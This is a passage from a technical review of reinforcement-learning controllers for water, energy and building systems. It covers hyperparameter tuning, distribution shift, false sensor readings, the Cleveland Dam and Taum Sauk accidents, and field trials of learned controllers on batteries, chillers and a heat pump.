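Lambregts points out that the other algorithms might do much better with their own settings. PPO's cost was twice DQN's, but the table doesn't show whether PPO is less suited to the task or just had the wrong settings.

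One setting can determine which algorithm ranks first. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a robot pushes a block to a target. When they lowered ε, the clipping limit in PPO's objective, from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of three related algorithms rose from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

Changing the reward is another form of tuning. Lambregts removed a small penalty that had pulled the water level towards the middle of its range, and trained the controller for longer. The two-year cost fell from 116,000 to 102,000 euros, and the time outside the range fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The cost gap to MPC shrank from 57 to 38 percent, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the new reward from that of the extra training.

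Rules and planners also have settings, but these usually get less tuning than an RL agent's. A pump rule has start and stop levels, and an MPC controller has a planning horizon, safety margins and objective weights. In the water task, the default rule kept its original thresholds, while DQN trained directly on the reward used for the comparison.

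## What happens when conditions differ from the simulator?

Most of the scores so far come from tests in the same simulator that trained the policy, often with demand or traffic data from the same source. A real dam or pumping station differs from its simulator from the first day, and the difference grows as weather, equipment and regulations change. Researchers call a difference between training and operating conditions a distribution shift.

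Ordinary tests can miss the effect of a shift in conditions. In Sammet's pump study, the failures appeared only on hand-picked demand patterns.

### Four kinds of difference

New inputs are values outside the training range, such as a record inflow, a heatwave or a price spike. The simulator's equations may still hold, but the policy was never trained on such values and has to extrapolate. For example, the pumped-storage trader that received only the price and the calendar did worse than a simple rule when prices were unlike those in training.

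Equipment and limits also change, so the same action can have a different effect, or a result that was once acceptable can stop being so. If a worn pump delivers 85 litres per second instead of the simulated 100, a policy that learned to start refilling a tank four hours before the morning peak would begin the peak 216 cubic metres short. Each observation would look normal on its own, so the fault would be hard to spot from any one of them. A new legal limit, such as the lower flood threshold at Lake Como, makes the training reward wrong even though the physics is unchanged.

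Measurements can be wrong or missing while the plant works normally. A level sensor can drift, freeze at its last value or stop reporting. If the software replaces a missing reading with zero, a policy will treat the tank as empty and keep pumping.

Deliberate interference means falsifying the measurements or the commands. Random errors in 24 sensors partly cancel out, but an intruder can choose errors that don't, so a test with random noise doesn't show the most damage an intruder could do.

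Training on a wider range of conditions helps most with new inputs. If the equipment changes, the simulator needs updating. If a measurement is wrong, the system usually needs a second sensor, because a policy can't recover information that none of its inputs contains.

### Why a neural policy can fail without warning

A neural network is a formula that returns a number for any input, whether or not training covered it. Suppose a very small network sets a pump's flow from the town's demand d, both in litres per second, and demand in training never exceeded 100:

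pump flow = 1.1 × d − 3 × max(0, d − 98)

At a demand of 90 the pump delivers 99, and at 100 it delivers 104, so the town has enough water throughout training. In a heatwave demand reaches 130, and the formula gives only 143 − 96 = 47. The second term makes the flow fall as demand rises, but it applies only above 98, where training had almost no data, so it barely affected the reward. Real neural networks contain hundreds of such bends. The output of 47 also doesn't look unusual, because the pump delivers that much on many quiet nights.

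A tank-level rule in the same town might run the pump at 110 whenever the tank is below 5 m. In the heatwave the town uses 20 litres per second more than the pump delivers, so the water level in a tank 10 m across falls by 0.92 m an hour. Starting from 5 m, the tank takes more than five hours to empty. Anyone can do this calculation before the heatwave. When the neural network controls the pump, the shortfall is 83 litres per second and the tank empties in about an hour and 20 minutes.

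The example is harsher than most real cases, because a learned policy usually also receives the tank level and may pump more as the tank falls. Whether it does so in a heatwave depends on whether its training included a falling tank and very high demand at the same time.

Rules also lose performance when conditions change, and they depend on a well-chosen threshold and an accurate sensor. In the pumped-storage study, the price rule captured less of the optimal profit in the later years. The learned policy with all the inputs lost more than the rule did but still finished well ahead. A large drop in a learned policy's performance is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a rule.

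### A drier Lake Como

Bertoni, Giuliani and Castelletti (2017), in *Scenario-based fitted Q-iteration for adaptive control of water reservoir systems under uncertainty*, measured how a small change in climate affects a learned dam policy. Their simplified model of Lake Como has one objective, a constant supply of 370 cubic metres per second. The penalty is the square of each day's shortfall, averaged over 730 days. They simulated climate change by raising or lowering the inflow by 3 or 5 percent.

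One study used ordinary fitted Q-iteration to train three policies, one each on the historical inflow, a 5 percent drier inflow and a 5 percent wetter inflow. It trained a fourth policy with a new method that adds the climate scenario to the state, so each training sample records the lake's storage, the release and a label for the climate. The regression trees interpolate between labels, so a single training run on three climates yields a policy for any climate in between.

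| Cost, in (m³/s)² | 5% less inflow | 3% less | 3% more | 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on historical inflow | 516.3 | 259.9 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on 5% less | 500.9 | 256.1 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Trained on 5% more | 514.3 | 258.3 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Scenario-based | 505.5 | 249.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

Under the historical inflow, the first policy's penalty was 48.2. With 5 percent less inflow, it was almost eleven times as high. The penalty squares the shortfall, which exaggerates the change, but the typical shortfall still roughly tripled, from 6.9 to 22.7 cubic metres per second.

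The policy accounted for very little of the rise in cost from 48 to 516. Inflow in this model averages close to the demand of 370 cubic metres per second, so a 5 percent cut in inflow removes about 18 cubic metres per second, which no release schedule can replace. Even the policy trained for this climate had a cost of 500.9, so retraining recovered only 15 of the 468 points, or about 3 percent. A study that reported only the rise would wrongly attribute the effect of the drought to the controller. A fair test under new conditions also needs the score of a policy trained for them.

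The scenario-based policy did best in the climate with 3 percent less inflow, which no policy had trained on. Its cost was 4 percent below that of the historical policy. The method can evidently interpolate between the climates it has trained on. However, all the policies trained and ran on versions of the same 730 days, so the experiment does not test other sequences of wet and dry spells.

Scaling a record up or down also leaves its timing unchanged, but a warmer climate brings more winter rain and earlier snowmelt, and the real lake has little room to store them. A spring flood that comes three weeks early could hurt farmers more than a 3 percent cut spread over the year. The model ignores floods, and its average inflow is more than twice the real lake's.

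The scenario-based policy also has a practical difficulty, because an operator must specify which climate scenario applies. If yearly inflow typically varies by 20 percent around its average, the average of n years has a standard error of about 20/√n percent, so a lasting change of 5 percent takes 64 years to reach two standard errors. The operator would have to choose the scenario from climate projections, long before the lake's own records could confirm it.

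### Wear and errors that multiply

The conventional controller does not always have the advantage when equipment changes. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a residual policy, which adds corrections to a conventional controller's output. The study varied the assumed severity of machine wear from 70 to 130 percent of its normal value without retraining.

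| Worst change under stressful operation | Learned | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Wear index | +12.7% | +19.7% |
| Error in following the target | +3.2% | +11.6% |
| Fall in efficiency | 0.21% | 0.59% |

Across the whole range, the learned controller's wear index also stayed about 20 percent below the conventional controller's in normal operation and 40 to 48 percent below it under stress. But the test changed one number in a formula that the learned controller had trained with, and a real machine may wear in ways that the formula leaves out.

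Errors grow when one installation feeds the next. *MARLIN* (2025), a method for controlling linked reservoirs, gives the Colorado River as an example. If 93 percent of the water released from each of its 15 reservoirs arrives at the next, only 35 percent reaches Lake Mead. *MARLIN* describes the other 65 percent as uncertainty, but the loss is uncertain only if the simulator may have the rate wrong. If the true rate is 91 percent, then after 14 transfers 27 percent of the water arrives instead of 36 percent, a quarter less than in training. Over a single transfer, the same error would reduce the water arriving by only 2 percent.

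### False readings in a simulated water network

In WDSEnv, the policy's actions take effect immediately and the measurements are always accurate. In a real network, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors and switch the pumps, and they exchange messages with a central supervisory computer. Salaorni's master's thesis, *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*, which predates Gym4ReaL, reports that researchers in 2015 found more than 60,000 such supervisory devices exposed on the internet. If control fails, tanks can overflow and homes can lose pressure.

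DHALSIM (Digital HydrAuLic SIMulator) models both layers. It runs the physical network, each PLC, the supervisory computer and any intruder as separate programs that communicate over an emulated computer network. Salaorni added a pause at every simulation step so that a learned controller can act. In the Anytown network, two PLCs send the tank levels and pressures to the supervisory computer, where a DQN policy chooses which of two pumps to run. A third PLC switches the pumps, and the simulation then advances ten minutes before the cycle repeats.

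Simulating one day took nine minutes, so simulating the 50 weeks of training would take more than two days. WDSEnv is about 50 times as fast, though it uses longer time steps and was timed on a different computer. Salaorni updated Epynet to EPANET 2.2 for this work and used the pressure-driven analysis. WDSEnv also runs on Epynet and has a similar reward, which makes it more likely that shortages can occur there too.

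Salaorni tested two policies on four weeks with different levels of demand. False tank-level readings affected about a third of each week. One policy had trained only on true readings. The other had trained on a mix of weeks with and without false readings, and it also received a signal marking when readings were false, as if from a perfect detector.

| Share of demand met | First policy, true readings | First policy, false readings | Second policy, false readings |
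|---|---|---|---|
| Very low demand | 86.4% | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| Low demand | 86.4% | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| Middle demand | 85.9% | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| High demand | 85.4% | 85.4% | 90.2% |

The first policy appears to lose nothing, but Salaorni warns that the false data also enter the supply score, so the score is unreliable in those tests. The reward was also misleading. When the readings made both tanks look almost empty during weeks of low demand, the policy's total reward rose quickly because the overflow penalty was calculated from the same readings. An operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the controller was improving. Safety measures therefore need a data source that stays accurate when the controller's inputs are false.

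The second policy had a low risk of overflow in all four weeks, while the first had a high risk in two. The false readings may have little to do with this difference. Salaorni noticed that the second policy seemed to ignore them, and it usually ran one pump at a time, which by itself prevents overflows. It also supposedly met more demand with less pumping, which is odd because more pumping normally raises the pressure. The first policy overfilled the tanks at low demand even with true readings, which Salaorni attributes to too little training. It is therefore hard to tell from these experiments how large the effect of the false readings is.

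### Two accidents with conventional automation

The following two accidents happened at sites with ordinary automatic controls and did not involve machine learning. Both began with faults that the benchmarks leave out.

Cleveland Dam stores part of greater Vancouver's drinking water. A hollow steel gate, 21 m wide and 7 m high, floats in a chamber at the top of the spillway. Letting water out of the chamber lowers the gate and releases water into the Capilano River, where people fish and swim. On 1 October 2020, the gate opened unexpectedly while staff were working on the sensors that control it. *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, a case study reviewed by the owner's staff, reports that the flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres per second and the river level from 1.8 to 4 m. The water swept at least five people downstream and killed two of them, a father and son.

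A week later the owner, Metro Vancouver, said the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. In the B.C. Dam Safety Program's annual report (2021), the provincial regulator also described the programming as faulty and attributed it to maintenance staff. The police, the coroner and the workplace safety agency were still investigating when that report appeared.

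The automation was a response to an accident in 2001, when the gate dropped and trapped four fishermen. The owner replaced the mechanical controls with electronic ones, but another unplanned release happened in 2002 while staff were putting the new system into service. The owner then added gauges, alarms for staff and more warning signs, but decided against a public warning system because of technical difficulties. A formal public safety assessment earlier in 2020 had found the dam consistent with good industry practice.

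The fault was in the programming that moves the gate, so a better policy would not have prevented this accident. DamEnv assumes the gates always carry out any release within their capacity. It has no maintenance mode, and no term in its reward depends on how fast the river rises. When the lake level is 0.6 m, its gates can pass 326 cubic metres per second, so a policy could order the same jump from 50 to 325 at any time. If downstream demand were 325, the jump would raise the reward.

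Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant in Missouri with its upper reservoir on a mountain top. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water poured over the wall and washed away the rock beneath it, and within 25 minutes the reservoir had emptied through a gap 200 m wide. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Construction and controls played role in Taum Sauk reservoir collapse*, the flood destroyed a park superintendent's house, but nobody died.

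FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), the work of investigators at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes how several safeguards failed together:

- The plant had originally kept the water at least 60 cm below the lowest part of the wall. After installing a new liner in 2004, the owner cut this margin to 30 cm, and the real margin may often have been only 8 cm.
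- The wall had sunk by as much as 60 cm since its construction.
- The pipe that held the level sensors came loose from the dam, so the sensors read too low.
- Two backup sensors, which stop the pumps when they get wet, sat higher than the lowest point of the wall. Water would already be flowing over the wall before it reached them.
- A change in the programming required both backup sensors to be wet before the pumps would stop.

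The last change shows that a small edit can make the backup much less reliable. If each backup sensor fails to respond 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, and either one can stop the pumps, the system fails only when both sensors do, or 0.25 percent of the time. If both must respond, it fails 9.75 percent of the time, 39 times as often. The usual reason for the change is that it reduces false alarms.

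The staff also had warnings. Waves had gone over the wall in September, and in October the staff found the loose pipe and lowered the shutdown level by 60 cm to compensate. By December the sensors' error had evidently exceeded that margin. The owner's consultants blamed the dam's design and stability as well as the controls.

Taum Sauk combined two of the four differences, a changed structure and wrong measurements. The pumps followed a simple, readable rule, to stop at a given water level, but they still pumped water over the reservoir wall because the level reading was wrong. EPANET in its standard form could not reproduce the accident, because it stops the inflow to a full tank.

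### What varied training and retraining cost

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to vary the simulator's inflows, pump strengths or sensor errors during training. The review *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) cites work that applied adaptive reinforcement learning to energy management in buildings under 17 future climates for 2040 to 2069.

A policy trained on varied conditions must compromise between them. In WDSEnv's default mix, extreme weeks make up 5 percent of training. A change to the policy that gains 10 points in each extreme week adds 0.5 points to the average, so it improves the overall score only if it loses less than about 0.53 points in each of the other weeks. If extreme weeks made up 16 percent of training, which is their share of the data, the change could lose up to 1.9 points in each of the other weeks. The mix therefore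 determines how much ordinary service the town gives up for protection in emergencies, and a utility should choose it deliberately.

In tests on drier and wetter versions of Lake Como, the policy trained on 5 percent less inflow had the lowest cost in the worst climate, 500.9 against 505.5 for the scenario-based policy. But when inflow was 3 percent above normal, its cost was 52 percent higher, at 9.6 against 6.3. That difference is small in terms of water, about 0.6 cubic metres per second in the typical shortfall. A designer who considers only the worst case would choose the drought policy, but averaging the four climates favours the scenario-based one. Bertoni and colleagues prefer averaging because designs for the worst case can be too cautious.

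The scenario-based policy lost no performance in the wetter climates, but it needed three times as many training samples and was given the correct climate label. Bertoni and colleagues report its results only for the four altered climates, so its performance under the historical inflow is unknown. In Salaorni's thesis, the policy trained with false readings was likewise never tested with true ones. Researchers who propose a robust policy should report its score under normal conditions, since a utility will use it mostly under those conditions.

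Algorithms designed for robustness do not remove the problem. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of more than 60 tasks, in areas such as robotics and multi-agent control, with added disturbances. These can alter the policy's observations, its actions, the reward or the environment itself, for example through wind or a change in gravity. They can be random or deliberately harmful, and they can occur together or at irregular intervals.

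Gu and colleagues' benchmark suite includes two kinds of test. In the first, a disturbance is present in both training and testing, which shows whether a policy can learn to handle it. In the second, the disturbance appears only in testing, as an unforeseen fault would. They ran PPO and SAC alongside algorithms built for robustness or safety, and report significant deficiencies in each. The tasks are too different from dams and pumps to predict how much performance would drop there, but the second test would be easy to copy. In DamEnv, for instance, a researcher could train a policy on accurate lake levels, then test it with readings that are 10 cm too low for a month and count the flood days. Ten centimetres of Lake Como is 14.6 million cubic metres, about a day's average inflow.

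The controller can instead be retrained once conditions have changed, which worked at every price level in the microgrid study. With a simulator as fast as the dam's, retraining takes very little computing. Updating the simulator takes more effort, because it requires measurements of the new conditions. Salaorni and colleagues caution that adapting DamEnv to another reservoir takes specialist knowledge, and that good records over many years may be hard to obtain. A reservoir whose climate has changed has the same problem, because its old records describe the old climate and its new ones cover only a short period. A sudden fault leaves no time for retraining, so the operator also needs monitoring and a fallback controller.

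Retraining can change any part of a policy's behaviour, so the operator has to repeat the original tests as well as run the new ones. With a threshold rule, an engineer can lower one limit and know that nothing else in the rule has changed.

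## What happened when learned controllers ran real equipment?

Learned controllers have run building cooling plants, a heat pump and home batteries for weeks or months at a time. In the best-documented trials of heating and cooling, they cut energy use by about 10 to 20 percent. In the battery trial, the electricity bill was a quarter higher under the learned controller than under simple rules. There is much less evidence for dams, lifts and town water networks.

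### Dams, pumps and lifts

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no trial of a learned controller at a working dam, hydropower plant or utility pumping station. The searches did not cover news reports, company announcements, or trials of lift dispatchers and commercial battery traders. Companies may have run such trials without publishing a paper.

In the closest work on water systems, learning methods did not control real equipment. Patel and colleagues designed their pump controller to recommend settings for the next 24 hours and tested it against a utility's records. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) describes learning methods that ran on a working drinking-water treatment plant but only predicted its behavior. Even prediction was difficult, because the readings were noisy and often incomplete, and the plant alternates between producing water and flushing its filters.

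Desalination plants already use a good deal of machine learning. *When the plant learns to run itself*, a July 2026 trade article by Novo, reviews the industry's most advanced digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular plants, and none of them uses reinforcement learning. According to Novo, the twins at Al Khobar in Saudi Arabia, Carlsbad in California and Singapore's water agency only recommend actions, and people decide. The article reports energy savings for one supplier, Gradiant, of up to 5 percent at a large plant and 18 percent at smaller ones. These figures are best read as company claims, and the software involved learns from past data rather than from its own actions.

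The reinforcement learning results in the article all come from simulation, including a 16 percent cut in operating costs from better timing of membrane cleaning. Mohtada Sadrzadeh, who researches such controllers at the University of Alberta, told Novo that real plants would probably start using them in a supporting role within three to five years. Sadrzadeh expects full automatic control to take five to ten years, mainly because operators have to trust it.

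### Four home batteries near Brussels

Of the four cases, only batteries have a detailed field comparison. From April to June 2024, Ruddick ran four controllers on four real home installations at a test site in Zellik, Belgium. Each had solar panels, a battery of between 3.6 and 15.3 kWh and a connection to the public grid. Electric heaters reproduced a household's recorded consumption and a car owner's recorded charging sessions, so the controllers' decisions affected no residents.

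Every 15 minutes, the controller in charge set the power of the battery and the car charger without human approval. A safety layer could override it every five seconds to keep the house within its circuit breaker's limit. The bill followed a Belgian contract with hourly prices, grid fees and taxes, and a monthly charge of 3.50 euros per kilowatt for the highest 15-minute peak.

| Controller | Measured cost over 48 days | Simulated cost of the same days | Difference |
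|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | €171.7 | €166.6 | +3% |
| Decision trees | €171.7 | €169.9 | +1% |
| MPC | €172.8 | €157.8 | +10% |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | €208.6 | +4% |

The rule-based controller used a battery-first approach and charged the car immediately at full power. Model predictive control (MPC) beat it by 5 percent in simulation, but on the real equipment MPC, the rules and the decision trees performed equally well. With perfect foresight, MPC would have cost about 138 euros, a fifth less than the rules.

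Ruddick traced about half of MPC's extra cost to programming errors. On one day, a car plugged in just as the controllers changed over, and the program planned without it. On another, a faulty meter left a gap in the data and the program read the remaining values in the wrong order, so it forecast solar power in the middle of the night and charged the car because of that forecast. The peak charge made these errors expensive, since one bad quarter-hour sets the peak for the whole month. The rules used far fewer inputs and had no comparable errors.

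Another part of the gap came from the simulator's 15-minute steps. Suppose the battery delivers a steady 1 kW while the house uses 2 kW for half of the interval and nothing for the other half. The simulator nets this to zero, but a real meter records 0.125 kWh bought and 0.125 kWh sold, and the household pays fees and taxes on the purchase. This added 4 percent to the learned controller's bill and less than 1 percent to the bill under the rules, which adjust the battery continuously. A controller might avoid most of this cost by telling the battery to hold grid power steady instead of battery output.

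The learned controller used TD3, an algorithm that chooses continuous actions. It learned to imitate the rules from three months of data, then kept learning on the equipment. Compared with the rules, it bought more electricity from the grid (992 kWh against 595 kWh) and sold back five times as much. Ruddick attributes this to exploration and too little time, with only 12 days on each house. In an earlier simulation study of a similar task, a learned controller took about 19 weeks to come within 5 percent of MPC and two years to match it.

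Its settings may also have held it back. The discount factor was 0.7 per 15-minute step, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes by the rule of thumb given earlier. A euro saved six hours later, when the evening peak arrives, counted for about 0.02 cents in training. The reward also left out the monthly peak charge, which was part of the bill. The trial is therefore weak evidence against learned battery control in general, though it does show how much poor settings can hurt performance.

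Ruddick trained the decision trees on data from January to March, when there was little sun, but ran them from April to June. In one house, the trees had learned to charge the battery from midnight onwards, which made sense in winter but wasted money in spring. Using the simple rules for that one battery would have saved about 10 euros, enough for the trees to beat the rules overall.

The trial ran for 67 days, of which 48 were usable. Circuit breakers tripped, two batteries stopped responding, a server restarted and a grid meter failed. None of the 19 lost days came from a bad decision by a learning algorithm, although one house's main breaker tripped because the safety layer ignored reactive power, which does no useful work but still loads the wires.

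### Two cooling plants run by DeepMind and Google

The longest of the well-documented trials tested learned controllers on cooling systems for large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month experiments at two sites with Trane Technologies, a building equipment company. At each site, the learned controller ran a chiller plant, which cools water and circulates it through the buildings' air conditioning. It used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's rule-based control at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a mixed-use commercial building.

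The controller operated the plant directly. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and considered about 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicted energy use and every quantity that had a limit over a fixed period ahead. The controller discarded combinations likely to break a limit and usually picked the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin where the networks disagreed. If no combination seemed safe, Trane's rules took over again.

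There was no simulator, so the neural networks had to learn from the plant. The existing rules had left less than a year of records, in which many settings never changed. A network trained on them could predict energy use well from the weather and the cooling demand while ignoring the settings, which made it useless for choosing between settings. Luo and colleagues checked for this by having the networks predict the effect of a change, such as making the chilled water half a degree warmer, and comparing the prediction with what engineers expected. They also gave more weight to data from days when the learned controller ran the plant, because those data were more varied. The plant produced only about 300 new examples a day, and the building managers expected the controller to match the old rules within a few weeks.

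Writing down the limits also took a lot of work. The managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever needed a complete list. The team ended up with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out with the managers which limits mattered. The learned controller kept within the limits on the measurements about as often as the rule-based controller did.

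Sensor readings drifted, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors. Chillers lost efficiency as their surfaces fouled and regained it after cleaning. The team also gave up on learning the order in which the chillers start, because the plant allowed changes only every few weeks and their effects were too slow to learn alongside the other decisions.

Before the trials, engineers tuned Trane's rules to prepare the plants, so the learned controller was compared with better-tuned rules than it would replace in an ordinary building. This makes the savings of 9 and 13 percent more credible, since they don't include the gain from tuning. But the controller saved most in cool weather and at low demand, when the machines had capacity to spare, and the trials ran in the months between hot and cold seasons. If it saved 15 percent in cool hours and 5 percent in hot ones, for example, it would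 save 12 percent in a trial with 70 percent cool hours but 9 percent over a year with 40 percent cool hours.

Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one DeepMind and Google described in 2018, which has cooled Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* nevertheless does not count the data centres as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that a learned policy, rather than predictive control, was running there. The distinction is hard to draw because a program that predicts the energy use of each option and picks the lowest works much like predictive control, but here the predictions come from the plant's own results after each action, not from an engineer's model.

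Other reported deployments are harder to assess. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a tuning system from Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA on four gas turbines, cooling controls at network sites of the telecoms company TELUS, and a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe where learned controllers took over the heating and cooling in 2020. It also lists DeepThermal, which adjusts combustion in thermal power stations. These accounts are second-hand, and some describe companies' own products, so they are only claims until someone publishes the comparison behind them.

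### A heat pump in an occupied house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each controller ran for about a month in winter and chose the thermostat setting every hour, leaving the rest to the heat pump's own electronics. Before this trial, the peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes that the researchers knew of totaled 43 days.

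The learned controller in this study is close to MPC. It plans 24 hours ahead with a simple model of how the house gains and loses heat, but it updates the model and the weights of its objective every night. It started by imitating the existing thermostat control, so it needed no simulator.

| | Average indoor temperature | Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | Saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference |
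|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat control | 19.9 °C | – | – |
| MPC | 19.1 °C | 18% (4 to 31) | 11% (7 to 15) |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.3 °C | 21% (3 to 38) | 8% (4 to 12) |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The first saving includes any gain from letting the house get colder, and the second excludes it. The learned controller saved 21 percent on the first measure and 8 percent on the second, which suggests that well over half of the 21 percent came from a cooler house. The occupants had asked for an average of 19.5 °C. They reported discomfort three times under the learned controller, once on the second day and twice in mid-February, when the house was at the 18 °C they had chosen for that hour.

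The difference between the two controllers is not statistically significant on either measure. On the first, the interval for the difference runs from 25 percent in favour of the learned controller to 20 percent in favour of MPC. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of days, so halving this one would take about four months of winter data for each controller instead of one.

By the end of the month, the nightly learning had also produced a model in which sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the controller didn't experiment enough to gather useful data, and that it planned in kilowatts but could only send a temperature to the thermostat, which had its own sensor elsewhere in the house. The heat pump often didn't follow the plan. The controller still produced savings because the model's physical structure kept the plans reasonable.

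Faults in the connection to the thermostat or the meters stopped the learned controller five times, for a total of about seven days. If a command never reaches the thermostat, MPC loses only one action, but a learning controller that records the command as carried out will also learn the wrong effect for it. The researchers recommend checking the thermostat's actual setting before using the data.

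### When two controllers cannot face the same day

A simulator can test every controller under the same January conditions, but a real building's weather, occupants and equipment differ from one January to the next. The trials above dealt with this in three ways.

Luo and colleagues switched between the learned controller and the rule-based one every day, so that both ran in similar weather and on the same mix of weekdays. They dropped the first two hours after each switch, because water that one controller had cooled would otherwise help the next. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

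Ruddick's four houses had different batteries and solar panels, so keeping each controller in one house would have favoured whichever got the best equipment. Four controllers can occupy four houses in 24 ways, and the trial used each arrangement for two days in total. The controllers changed over at 15:00, and the system charged every battery to 100 percent beforehand so that no controller started with an empty one. Ruddick also computed the perfect-foresight cost for the days and houses each controller had received. The four results lay between 137.9 and 139.5 euros, so no controller had noticeably easier conditions. The measured gap between MPC and the rules was 1.1 euros, smaller than this 1.6 euro spread, so it doesn't show that either was better.

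Mulayim and colleagues could not alternate, since they ran MPC in early 2023 and the learned controller in early 2025. They fitted a straight line to each controller's daily electricity use:

energy per day = slope × (average outdoor temperature − 9.8 °C)

Daily energy use fell by 5.25 kWh for each degree of outdoor warming under the ordinary control, 4.29 kWh under MPC and 4.14 kWh under the learned controller. On a day averaging 0 °C, the fitted lines give 51, 42 and 41 kWh. All three lines reach zero at the same temperature, so the percentage saving depends only on their slopes and is the same at any outdoor temperature. The method corrects for the weather but not for other changes in the house over two years, and the confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from those changes.

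Many researchers simulate the old controller instead of measuring it. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling, covering 206 tests. They found higher savings where researchers had simulated the old controller. A building model is typically wrong by about as much as the 10 to 20 percent that advanced control saves. Somebody also has to tune the model by hand, and may bias it toward the savings they hope to find.

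Tests of part of a building also gave higher savings, 27 percent of energy in commercial buildings against 13 percent for whole ones. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, explain why with a simulated house in which an advanced controller heats one quarter and an ordinary thermostat the rest. Over five cold days the controlled quarter cost 1.83 dollars less to heat, because the controller kept it cooler. But heat leaked in from the other rooms, whose bill rose by 1.21 dollars, so the house as a whole saved 0.62. When electricity prices change slowly, the error relative to the true saving is

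heat flow per degree through the inner walls / heat flow per degree through the outer walls

In the example, this ratio is 90 / 45 = 2, so the apparent saving is about three times the true one. For a room with no outside walls, none of the apparent saving is real.

Short tests can also overstate savings. In homes, cost savings averaged 57 percent in tests of under a week and 22 percent in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that the walls and floors start the short tests warm and end them cold, so reheating them adds to the ordinary controller's measured costs.

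When a trial alternates controllers on a system that stores something, each controller inherits the conditions the other left. Daily alternation should work in a pump trial if the tanks are equally full at each changeover. A lift group would probably be the easiest of the four to test, since the building could change dispatchers overnight and record hundreds or thousands of trips a day. Dams are the hard case, because a release in May affects the reservoir in August. Researchers would probably have to run the learned policy for years and simulate the old rule on the recorded inflows. That simulation should be more reliable for a lake than for a building, because a lake's level can be calculated from inflow and release with simple arithmetic. But if people ran the dam before, researchers would still have to decide what those operators would have done.

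### What the published record leaves out

Khabbazi and colleagues excluded tests with simulated baselines, small controlled areas or less than a week of data. Among the remaining 29 percent of papers, cost savings averaged 16 percent in homes and 13 percent in commercial buildings, weighted by test length. These figures reflect model predictive control more than reinforcement learning, which was used in 23 of the original 206 tests.

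In the 53 remaining tests, energy savings ranged from −0.4 to 60.4 percent, and the lowest cost saving was 1.3 percent. Almost no published test shows advanced control doing worse than the system it replaced. We would expect some clear losses when savings vary this much and faults are as common as in the Belgian and Indiana trials. The most likely explanation is that most failed trials are never published. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that researchers are under pressure to publish and that impressive results are easier to publish. Only 9 percent of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings.

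Ruddick's trial was published even though the learned controller cost 26 percent more than the rules. It compared four methods, so there was something to report whichever of them lost. A trial that compares one new controller with the old one may go unpublished if the new one loses.

Companies also have commercial reasons for silence. Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, note that a start-up may find it harder to charge a competitive price if it discloses the cost of installation. To their knowledge, Siemens ended its work on model predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016 and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. They argue that few companies have adopted the technology because the business case is unproven, unattractive or both.

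In one office trial that Henze and colleagues cite, installing model predictive control (MPC) on two floors took ten person-months of engineering. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new house would need about nine days of work for their MPC and six for their learned controller, including four days in each case for sensors and connections. A day of an engineer's time in the United States can cost more than 1,000 dollars, which they estimate is several years of savings in a typical home.

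A building owner may not need to keep the advanced controller. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, MPC cut the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40 percent over 31 test days. According to Henze and colleagues, the laboratory's engineers then programmed ordinary schedules that imitated MPC and kept much of the saving.

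## What can be checked before a learned controller is connected?

How much harm a bad policy can do depends on the plant's protective equipment. Most plants have devices that act regardless of the main controller's commands, such as a valve that opens at a set pressure or a switch that stops a pump when a tank is full. Engineers call these independent protection layers. They cover different dangers in dams, lifts, microgrids and water networks, so an operator should first work out what could still go wrong even if every layer worked.

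### What the protection underneath covers

A bad lift dispatcher mainly causes long waits, because it cannot override the equipment that keeps each car safe. Springs apply the brake whenever the power fails, and a mechanical governor clamps the car to its rails if it goes too fast. In a fire, a separate mode has to take over from the dispatcher.

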